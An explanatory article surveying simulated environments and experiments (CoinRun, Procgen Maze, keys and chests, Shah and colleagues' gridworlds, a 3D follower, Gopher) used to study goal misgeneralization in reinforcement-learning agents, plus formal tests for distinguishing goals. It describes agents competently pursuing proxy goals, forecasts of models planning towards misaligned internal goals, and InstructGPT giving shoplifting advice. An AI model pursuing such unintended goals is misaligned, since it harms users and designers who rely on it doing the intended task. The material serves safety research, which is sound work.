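# Choosing environments for studying goal misgeneralization inside agents

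## Goal misgeneralization and the environments used to study it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent, in a situation unlike its training, remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using simple video games. Much of the research into what happens inside such agents still uses small simulated worlds, because researchers can move a single object, retrain the agent in a day or two and read every number in its network.

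### Reward, policy and goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by rewarding it. The agent acts in an environment, a simulated world with its own observations, actions, rules and reward. A level is one concrete instance of an environment, such as a single maze layout. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, which in many environments is zero at nearly every step. The function that turns the observation into an action is the policy, here a neural network whose weights start out random. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Many agents have a second output, the value function or critic, which estimates the reward still to come from a state $s$: $V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below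 one, makes later rewards count for less. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common training algorithm in this field, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic's estimate. The critic therefore shapes the policy during training but does not choose the actions, so removing it after training does not change the agent's behavior.

In an invented example, a simulated delivery cart earns reward for reaching a charging station, which is beside the lift in every training building. Its designers then put it in a building where the station is far from the lift. If the cart steers round the furniture, takes the shortest route to the lift and parks there, that is goal misgeneralization. Spinning on the spot or driving into a wall would be a capability failure, because the cart would no longer be acting competently towards any goal. The intended goal is to reach the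 station, and reaching the lift is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earned nearly the same reward during training. The new building is a distinguishing level, because pursuing the proxy there loses reward under the intended goal.

A wrongly specified reward can also make the cart park by the lift. Suppose the designers had no good way to detect the station and gave reward whenever the cart came within a metre of the lift. The cart would then be doing what it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization by the agent's score on its training reward, which is high when the reward is misspecified and low when the agent misgeneralizes. Correcting the reward function therefore doesn't help with goal misgeneralization, where the reward function was already correct.

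To define when an agent "pursues a goal", Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that it takes. In the first, the agent is optimizing some reward function $R$. Averaging over the candidate reward functions, weighted by a prior $\eta$, gives $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$. In the second, the agent is a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it, and averaging over such rules in the same way gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The cart meets this definition because a straight run to the lift is likely for an agent rewarded for reaching the lift and unlikely for an arbitrary rule. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and that the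 sums become intractable in large environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term without the formalism of reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs that task well without further tuning, and the model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform well. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. This definition is stricter in one respect, because a cart that could not learn to find stations away from lifts, even with some quick retraining, would count as a capability failure however smoothly it drove to the lift.

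### What training leaves open

A cart that seeks stations and a cart that seeks lifts take the same routes through every training building and collect the same reward, so the two can't be distinguished from the training record, however high the score. Shah and colleagues describe this as two settings of the network's weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and a training algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

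Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback along the way. They name two preconditions. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent tends to memorize action sequences and fail in new levels. Some proxy must also track the reward in training and diverge from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. To find out whether it did, researchers have to test it on levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

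A competent agent with the wrong goal is more worrying than an incompetent agent that has accidents, because it can steer itself into states that its designers would never have accepted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) extends this concern to large systems. It forecasts that advanced models fine-tuned on human feedback will likely plan towards misaligned, internally represented goals that persist beyond the fine-tuning data.

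### What "inside" can mean

Unlike the definitions above, that forecast is about an agent's internals. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal. Saying that a goal is "inside" an agent is therefore an extra claim, and people have meant different things by it.

The weakest version is a feature that detects an object, such as a unit in the cart's network that becomes active whenever a charging station is in view. Such a unit can exist even if nothing downstream depends on it. A representation of a target is stronger: it is a pattern of activations that encodes where the cart is heading, so a different pattern would send it elsewhere. A plan is a set of activations that encodes steps before the cart takes them, such as the corridor it will turn into ten moves from now. The value estimate is the critic's output, which might rise as the cart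 nears the lift. Because the critic does not choose the cart's actions, evidence about the value estimate is not yet evidence about what the policy pursues.

The most demanding reading goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined "mesa-optimization" for the case where a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for good actions according to its own objective. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and they do not claim to have shown mesa-optimization. Neel Nanda raises the alternative in *200 COP in MI*, his list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability (the reverse-engineering of neural networks), where he asks whether such agents model their environment or are just "a big bundle of learned heuristics".

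Three tools recur in attempts to find out.

An attribution map, or saliency map, shows which parts of the input, or which internal features, most affect an output. A common method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. The map shows where the network is sensitive but not why. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) stress this limit for Atari agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

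A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict a fact, such as whether the station is to the left, from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the policy may not use it.

An activation intervention edits or swaps a network's internal activations during a run to see whether behaviour changes. Nanda advises starting with two nearly identical inputs that lead to different actions, so that swapping activations between them isolates the part of the network responsible for the difference.

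Retargeting means using an intervention of this kind to make the agent pursue a goal the researcher chose, without retraining it on that goal. Researchers also use the term "model organism", borrowed from biology, for a system they build or choose because it shows a known failure that they can study under controlled conditions.

### The 2019 proposals

Proposals for building such a model organism appeared on internet forums three years before the 2022 papers. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) listed experiments on whether a trained model adopts the objective that its training rewarded. One of them, "Objective unidentifiability", was to train a model in an environment where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then test it in environments where those objectives would lead to different behavior.

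Hubinger then made a fuller proposal on 23 September 2019, using a maze as an example. An agent trains on small mazes in which a green arrow marks the end. It then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might fail to navigate at all, find the end as intended, or navigate skilfully to the arrow.

Hubinger worried that an experiment could prove something trivial, since a researcher who builds two reward functions to be identical on the training data should not be surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. The environment therefore had to be natural enough that its proxies did not look planted, yet simple enough that a researcher could guess the likely proxies and design a test for each. These requirements conflict, and each environment described below balances them differently. Hubinger preferred a physics sandbox, with Minecraft and gridworlds as alternatives.

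The proposal also predicted that agents would favour proxies that are easier to optimize and simpler to specify in terms of the input. Proxies that produce the reward as a side effect would appear early. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep will clean the room in the process. A robot whose goal is a full dustpan, and which cleans the room to fill it, would appear later because it has to plan ahead. Hubinger also argued that the network must perform some kind of internal search, or it would have no objective that could fail to generalize. One reader replied that learned heuristics that look nothing like search can also remain competent in new situations. The 2022 definitions are in line with the reader's view and do not require search.

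Within days, Matthew Barnett suggested a game in which an agent walks through a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it, any key opens any chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that only tries to collect keys will keep running into chests and do well. At test time the proportions are reversed, and the same agent wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which was useful when food was scarce but is harmful now. To make judging the result less subjective, he proposed checking whether the trained agent behaves more like a hand-coded perfect key collector or a hand-coded perfect chest opener. A commenter thought misgeneralization would be more likely if the agent saw only the five-by-five patch around it, because an agent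 that saw the whole board could easily learn to fetch the nearest key and then go to the nearest chest. Langosco and colleagues later built versions of both the maze and the key game.

### Four families of environment

**Gridworlds.** A gridworld is a board of tiles, each empty or holding an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. Safety researchers adopted gridworlds early. DeepMind (2017) published a set with tasks about off switches and side effects, and called such simple environments a necessary step. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes Minigrid, the best-known general library. Its agent receives the tiles in view, the direction it faces and a short text instruction. In the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, a typical task, the view is a seven-by-seven array of tiles with three numbers each. The agent has seven actions, including turning, moving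 forward and picking up objects, but only three have any effect in this task. The agent and the goal start in random places, so levels vary.

Gridworlds are especially easy to edit. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues generated the world for one of their tasks with 26 lines of code, and a researcher can change the reward by overriding a single function. The inputs are small, so the networks can be small too, commonly with well under a million weights. Training runs are also short, with 200,000 steps in the same case study, so a researcher can retrain an agent many times on ordinary hardware. However, the task can be too easy to be informative. Nanda points out that an agent that memorizes a fixed series of steps has little inside it worth interpreting.

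*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced **Procgen**, a suite of 16 arcade-style games. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and has 15 discrete actions. A program generates practically endless levels, varying the layout, graphics and placement of objects, so researchers can hold some levels back for testing. Most of the games need almost no memory, and the standard agent looks at one frame at a time. This makes its internals easier to study, because all the input that determines an action is in a single frame.

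Procgen's code is open, and Langosco and colleagues adapted it to fix or move the rewarded object. Modifying it takes more work than modifying a gridworld, since the games are compiled programs with their own physics and graphics. The usual network is the Impala-CNN, a convolutional image network with 15 layers. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 626,256 parameters at standard width and 1.44 million at double width. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) uses a triple-width version with 4.4 million parameters for slightly larger images. About 84 percent of the standard network's parameters are in one dense layer after the convolutions, which leaves roughly 100,000 in the layers where researchers usually look for visual features. Cobbe and colleagues say a full run of 200 million steps takes about 24 GPU hours, and a run of 25 million steps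 on the easy setting takes about 3. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 GPU hours per agent.

**Atari.** *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a platform, built around an emulator, that turns games for the Atari 2600 console into reinforcement-learning tasks. The screen is 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, the joystick allows 18 actions, and the reward is the change in score. Most agents receive the last four frames, reduced to greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. Levels barely vary. The console is deterministic, and Cobbe and colleagues object that agents "perpetually encounter near-identical states", so a high score may reflect memorized trajectories. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) added some randomness through "sticky actions", where the emulator occasionally repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one.

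Commercial developers made the Atari games for human players, so any proxy in them is accidental and nobody can accuse the experimenter of planting it. This partly addresses Hubinger's worry about triviality. However, the games' source code is closed. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by overwriting the console's 128 bytes of working memory while the game runs. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, writing zeros into cells 77 to 86 turns every car black. *Pong* stores the opponent's paddle position in two cells, but changing one of them has no effect, so the researcher has to find the other. The method cannot change anything that isn't stored in working memory.

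*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removes much of that obstacle by reimplementing more than 45 of the games in editable source code that runs on a graphics processor. Researchers can now move the ladders in *Kangaroo*, which they could not do by editing memory. Training from pixels for 100 million steps takes under an hour on one A100 processor, compared with many hours on the older emulator. The rewrites match the originals in how agents learn on them, but they do not match frame by frame, so policies do not transfer directly between the two. Anyone who wants to study an existing Atari agent still has to edit memory. The standard network is small and shallow. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists three convolutional layers and one dense layer of 512 units, which comes to about 1.7 million weights. A standard run lasts 200 million frames,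 or 50 million decisions, because the agent acts on every fourth frame.

In continuous control environments, the agent moves a simulated body, usually in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It normally receives a list of measurements rather than an image. In HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, these are 17 numbers for positions, angles and velocities, and the action is six motor torques, each between −1 and 1. The body starts from nearly the same pose on the same floor every time. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues describe most of these benchmarks as fixed, single tasks and find physics simulators much harder to extend than a gridworld. Changing a limb's weight or the floor's friction is simple, but adding rooms, objects and alternative destinations takes much more work. Policies are tiny, typically two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, which for HalfCheetah means at most about 70,000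 weights, and a run of one to a few million steps takes hours. The standard reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. This leaves the agent few objects to confuse with one another, so a researcher who wants a clear proxy goal generally has to add one.

### Three senses of transfer

Small environments are useful for studying goal misgeneralization only if something carries over to large systems. That could be a phenomenon, a research method or a specific internal mechanism, and evidence that one carries over is not evidence that the others do.

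Goal misgeneralization transfers to large systems if they also pursue unintended goals competently after correct training. Shah and colleagues argue that they do, with examples ranging from gridworlds to a language model of 280 billion parameters. A single sound example shows that the phenomenon exists at that scale, but not how common it is. Sound examples are harder to get with language models. *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, a 2026 guide, warns that conflicting instructions or unintended nudges can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is an artifact of the set-up. Such flaws are easier to find in a gridworld with a dozen rules.

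A method transfers if it gives correct answers on the larger network. Probes and activation interventions apply in principle to any neural network, and lessons from large networks could also carry over to small ones. Nanda, who works on language models, lists as an open question how far that field's lessons apply to reinforcement-learning agents. To check a method, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer, and small agents are a good source of such cases.

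A mechanism transfers if the same internal arrangement appears in another system, such as a particular set of channels that encodes the target's location. This is the most specific claim and the least likely to hold. Positions in a convolutional network's channel correspond to positions in the input image, and a language model that reads text has no such image. Even so, the probing method that found the channels in a maze agent might also find a goal in a language model, stored in a quite different form.

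## Behavioural tests in Procgen games and gridworlds

Before looking inside an agent for a misgeneralized goal, researchers need evidence from its behaviour that it has one. To get this evidence, they train the agent on levels where the intended goal and a proxy lead to the same place, then move it without further training to levels where the two lead to different places, and record where it goes. They also have to show that the agent can still play in the new levels. Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their own examples: the model must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, it must visibly keep its skills there, and its new behaviour must be close to optimal for some non-trivial task. The task must be non-trivial because even an agent stuck in a corner behaves optimally for the task of staying there.

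Capability failures look different from goal misgeneralization. In the slides for their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent whose input image has the wrong contrast. When Shah and colleagues flipped the image vertically for an agent in a 3D world, the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

### The coin in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right. A level ends when the character gets the coin or touches an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps. The designers built the game to study a different problem, so its proxy goal was there by accident. This partly answers Hubinger's worry about planted proxies, although safety researchers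 did build the test levels to expose it.

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first reported the experiment, and Langosco and colleagues extended it a year later. Their agent has no memory of earlier frames, and one convolutional network feeds both its policy and its critic. They trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the end, then tested it in new levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agent avoided the obstacles, ran to the far end and generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten random seeds. Shah and colleagues replicated the result and published videos in which the character dodges monsters, reaches the end without the coin and stays there until time runs out.

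Failure rates in *CoinRun* are hard to state because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with random coin positions, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Their baseline, a script that picks at random among three rightward moves, got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage comes from being better at staying alive.

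Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins. They trained a network with memory using another algorithm, V-MPO, and averaged over ten seeds. The failure therefore doesn't depend on PPO or on a memoryless network. It remains unclear whether the coin influences these agents weakly or not at all.

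### How little it takes to remove the failure

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20 percent of the training levels. They counted dying or getting stuck on ordinary levels as a capability failure, and missing a randomly placed coin but carrying on to the end as goal misgeneralization. Randomizing the coin in 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, removed most of the goal misgeneralization, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the spread of coin positions instead. When they trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, it went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

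This helps anyone who already knows that the coin's position is the problem, but it also means that a few stray distinguishing levels in CoinRun's training set could remove most of the effect a researcher hoped to study. The training levels therefore need checking as carefully as the test levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later modelled three gridworlds on these games to compare how robust different training methods are.

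### Corners and keys

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese. Langosco and colleagues adapted Hubinger's maze proposal by keeping the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training. When they tested the mouse in mazes with the cheese in a random place, it went to the upper right corner. They then weakened the correlation between the cheese and the corner by training with the cheese placed at random within a corner region, whose size they varied from 1 to 16. Test reward rose as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised them.

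CoinRun agents needed much less variation in training to learn the intended goal. One possible reason is that coins could appear anywhere in the 2 percent of CoinRun levels that were randomized, while cheese placed in a small corner region is still near the corner, so a mouse that goes there first loses little. That can't be the whole explanation, because the coins in Shah and colleagues' experiment also stayed near the end of the level. The games, networks and training algorithms differ as well, and these experiments don't separate their effects. A threshold measured in one environment is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another.

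Keys and chests, a game Matthew Barnett proposed, rewards the agent only for opening chests, so collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for reward even during training. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test time the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although each key opens only one chest, so it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen.

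The inventory mistake suggests that the agent is drawn to anything that looks like a key, because an agent that sought keys only to open chests would have no reason to chase keys it already had. The other detours are weaker evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of later rewards by only about 2 percent. Even an agent with the intended goal would have learned little about avoiding such detours.

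### What Shah and colleagues' examples add

In all three games, an experimenter rearranged the objects between training and testing. Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in settings where the change happens in other ways.

Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld is a 14 by 14 board with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of +1 for collecting an apple and -1 if a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent carries a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster, so shields are useful only while monsters remain. Agents were trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then all tested on 200 steps. Monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a board without them. In the longer test, these agents destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which meant they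 collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

The agent's own success, given more time, created the unfamiliar situation, without anyone moving anything. The 25-step agents also shifted partly towards apples once the monsters were gone, so the result is a matter of degree. This makes the example more realistic than CoinRun but harder to score, since no single choice in a level shows which goal the agent has.

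The tree gridworld does away with the division between training and testing. An agent on a 10 by 10 board gets +1 for each tree it chops, and it learns continuously with no resets. When $n$ trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right),$$

with $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$, $r_{\max} = 0.3$ and $n_{\max} = 10$. That works out to about 0.29 with nine trees and 0.09 with one, but one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always paid off. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared most boards and earned almost nothing for a long time, before eventually learning to leave small stands of trees alone. With $r_{\min}$ set to zero, the trees never came back.

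It is unclear whether the agent in the tree gridworld shows goal misgeneralization or just hasn't finished learning. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that a little tuning would make the model good at the intended task, and this agent took a long time to recover. However, it had destroyed the source of its own training signal, so slow recovery doesn't show that the skill was hard to learn. The example is most useful for showing how an agent can do damage faster than training corrects it. It is also hard to build on, because Shah and colleagues never released the code. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* describes a rebuild from mid-2024 in the style of a Procgen game. An agent was training in the rebuild, but the failure had not yet been reproduced.

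The 3D example was not designed to make the agent fail. The agent has to visit five coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knows the order is sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could have detected the problem from its observations, which included the reward it had just received.

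In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin scores zero, as it would by standing still, whereas an agent that skilfully follows a bad guide does worse than one with no skill. One complication is that the follower's training also included an auxiliary task of predicting its partner's relative position. This task didn't reward following, but it pushed the network to keep track of the partner, which may have made following easier to learn.

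In their 2022 language-model example, Shah and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher a prompt with ten worked dialogues about sums such as $x + y - 3$. In every dialogue, the computer asks for the values of exactly two unknowns and then answers. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked a redundant question first, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2, even though the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The example shows that a few demonstrations can leave the intended goal ambiguous, just as millions of training steps can. But a model that was only imitating the format of the dialogues would behave the same way, so the example is weak evidence that Gopher was pursuing a goal.

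The language model InstructGPT is only a possible case of goal misgeneralization. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. However, the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice. This doubt about what was rewarded doesn't arise in a gridworld, because the reward function is a few lines of code.

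### A goal or a habit?

The proxies in these experiments require different things of an agent. The CoinRun agent needs to know where the obstacles are to keep moving right, but it doesn't need to represent a destination. The maze agent has to find its way to a particular place. The keys agent has to recognize a kind of object and go to wherever it is, and the agent in the 3D world has to track something that moves. These differences matter when choosing an environment for studying agents' internals, because an agent with no destination may have no representation of one for researchers to find.

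There is a good case that the agent goes right only out of habit. Langosco and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, and the results favoured the second explanation. Armstrong and colleagues show a scene in which their standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

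The formal definition doesn't settle the question either. Langosco and colleagues tested it in a 20 by 20 gridworld, using scripted paths that imitated four cases: ordinary success, a robust agent, goal misgeneralization, and a capability failure in which the agent wanders at random unless it comes across a route it has memorized. A "device" in that test is a rule that picks an action from the type of cell in front of the agent. "Move right, and jump if something is in the way" is nearly such a rule. If someone could do the same calculation for CoinRun, the device explanation might well prove the better one.

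The case for calling it a goal uses a looser standard, which Koch and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under his "intentional stance", a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it will do. Describing the agent as trying to get as far right as possible predicts its behaviour on thousands of unseen levels, where the obstacles vary too much for any fixed sequence of button presses to work. The same description also predicts the failure. On this view, a goal need not be stored anywhere in the network, and it differs from a flexible habit only in degree.

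In a maze, the route to the upper right corner often leads down or left for a while, so an agent that simply preferred moving up and right would get stuck in the first dead end. The mouse still reached the corner. These detours make its behaviour much harder to explain as a directional habit than the CoinRun agent's, although the mouse could still be relying on learned rules about maze shapes rather than anything like a plan.

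More recent evidence also favours the goal reading, at least for mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in 8 by 8 mazes, some on one object and most on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to fit a single score for each object, separately for each agent, so that the object with the higher score should usually be reached first. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half.

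So the agents chose consistently. They also kept some attraction to features of the first object after training on the second, which rules out the view that an agent pursues only what it was last trained on. A sceptic can still reply that resemblance to the training object explains the consistency. If an agent heads for whatever most resembles that object, the degree of resemblance ranks all the objects, and a model that gives each object a score will fit the agent's choices. The result supports describing the agents as having preferences, but only evidence from inside the network can show that they represent a target.

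### Proposed fixes

Randomizing the coin's position works only if the designers can supply reward in the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues wanted an agent that didn't need this reward. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, first learns from ordinary CoinRun levels which situations earn reward. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving reward, and compares what it finds with its training data. From this comparison it constructs two candidate reward functions, which correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

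A "prudent" version of the agent pursues the average of the two candidate reward functions, and it got the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels. In the other version, a person looks at one typical high-reward image for each candidate and picks the right function. The agent then trains on the new kind of level for 100,000 steps with that function as its reward. This version got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than four-fold improvement because the margin over the rightward script grew from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. The success rate itself rose from 59 to 72 percent, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Their example of the agent turning back for a coin it had passed, which the standard agent did not do, is better evidence that the goal changed.

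Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried language model feedback in the maze with the cheese in the corner instead of CoinRun. They paused training two-thirds of the way through, showed GPT-4 samples of the agent's routes, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 identified the confound between the cheese and its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of routes, and trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this model providing the reward.

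The method improved test reward for seven sizes of the corner region and made no difference for three. GPT-4 could solve only 10 percent of the mazes but correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77 percent of cases. This is encouraging for the idea that weaker systems could supervise more skilled ones. However, the method didn't help in the original form of the problem, where the cheese was always in the same corner. In those mazes, a mouse that seeks cheese takes the same routes as one that seeks the corner, so even a better reward function can't distinguish them.

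In both studies the researchers knew the two possible goals in advance. ACE produced two candidates for a problem with two known answers. GPT-4 named the right confound, but in the example that Nait El Barj and Sautory print, it was one of eight possible problems, alongside moving walls, larger mazes and decoy cheeses, and the researchers chose which one to act on. Success in such cases shows that a method can choose between known alternatives when it has access to levels that distinguish them, but not that it would find a proxy nobody had thought of. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating the relevant kinds of variation as a core difficulty for any fix based on more diverse training. They suggest taking many features that stayed fixed during training, varying each one at test time, and counting how often the agent turns out to have the wrong goal.

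## Theory: when an environment can tell two goals apart

In the experiments above, researchers mostly judged whether an agent was pursuing a goal by watching its behavior, and they chose test levels by thinking about what it might have learned. The theory formalizes both steps. It shows which levels can distinguish two goals, how rare those levels can be in training before they stop helping, and what can't be learned about an agent's goals from its behavior alone.

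### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their comparison between "agents", which optimize a reward, and "devices", which follow a fixed rule, from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who wanted to turn Dennett's intentional stance into something a computer could calculate. If an observer starts with even odds between the two explanations, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system which took path $\tau$ is an agent:

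$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with examples from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to the board, without any search. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A high probability of agency therefore means only that a goal is the better description of the behaviour.

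Langosco and colleagues used scripted paths in a 20 by 20 gridworld. They treated every accessible square as a possible goal and all goals as equally likely beforehand. They assumed that an agent usually takes a best step towards its goal but sometimes makes a mistake, and they averaged over all error rates. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation of the path.

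| Scripted path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates the capability failure from the other three cases. It doesn't separate the misgeneralizing path from the robust one, since both are clearly goal-directed. The definition distinguishes those two by the misgeneralizing path's low reward in the test environment. The formula sorts clean, hand-made cases correctly, but Langosco and colleagues did not apply it to a trained network.

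In larger environments, the agent side of the comparison is the hard part to compute. To calculate how likely an agent with a given goal is to take a certain path, a researcher has to know how to pursue that goal optimally, so they have to solve the environment again for every candidate goal. A 20 by 20 board has at most 400 candidate goal squares, and finding a route to each is easy. In CoinRun, a goal could involve any combination of objects, positions and visual features, and there is no simple way to solve the game for even one such goal. Langosco and colleagues mention training a new agent on each candidate reward and recording its paths, but they consider this intractable too. They add that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into a division between agents and devices.

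### Distinguishing levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues start from two known reward functions, the intended goal $R$ and the proxy $\tilde R$, and ask whether training on a given mix of levels would rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. This question is narrower than whether an agent has a goal, and easier to answer.

The expected return $V^R(\pi, \ell)$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average in level $\ell$ when $R$ is the reward. Regret is how far this falls short of the best possible return in the same level:

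$$G^R(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi', \ell) - V^R(\pi, \ell).$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than $C$ under the intended goal, so $C$ is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of optimizing the proxy.

Consider a mouse in a maze, where the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest route to both is the same, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the level is normally distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there. But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy scores zero on the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is. If walls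 cut off only the corner, all policies are equally good at the proxy, including those that ignore the cheese. The level is therefore still distinguishing, although a particular corner-seeking mouse might happen to eat the cheese.

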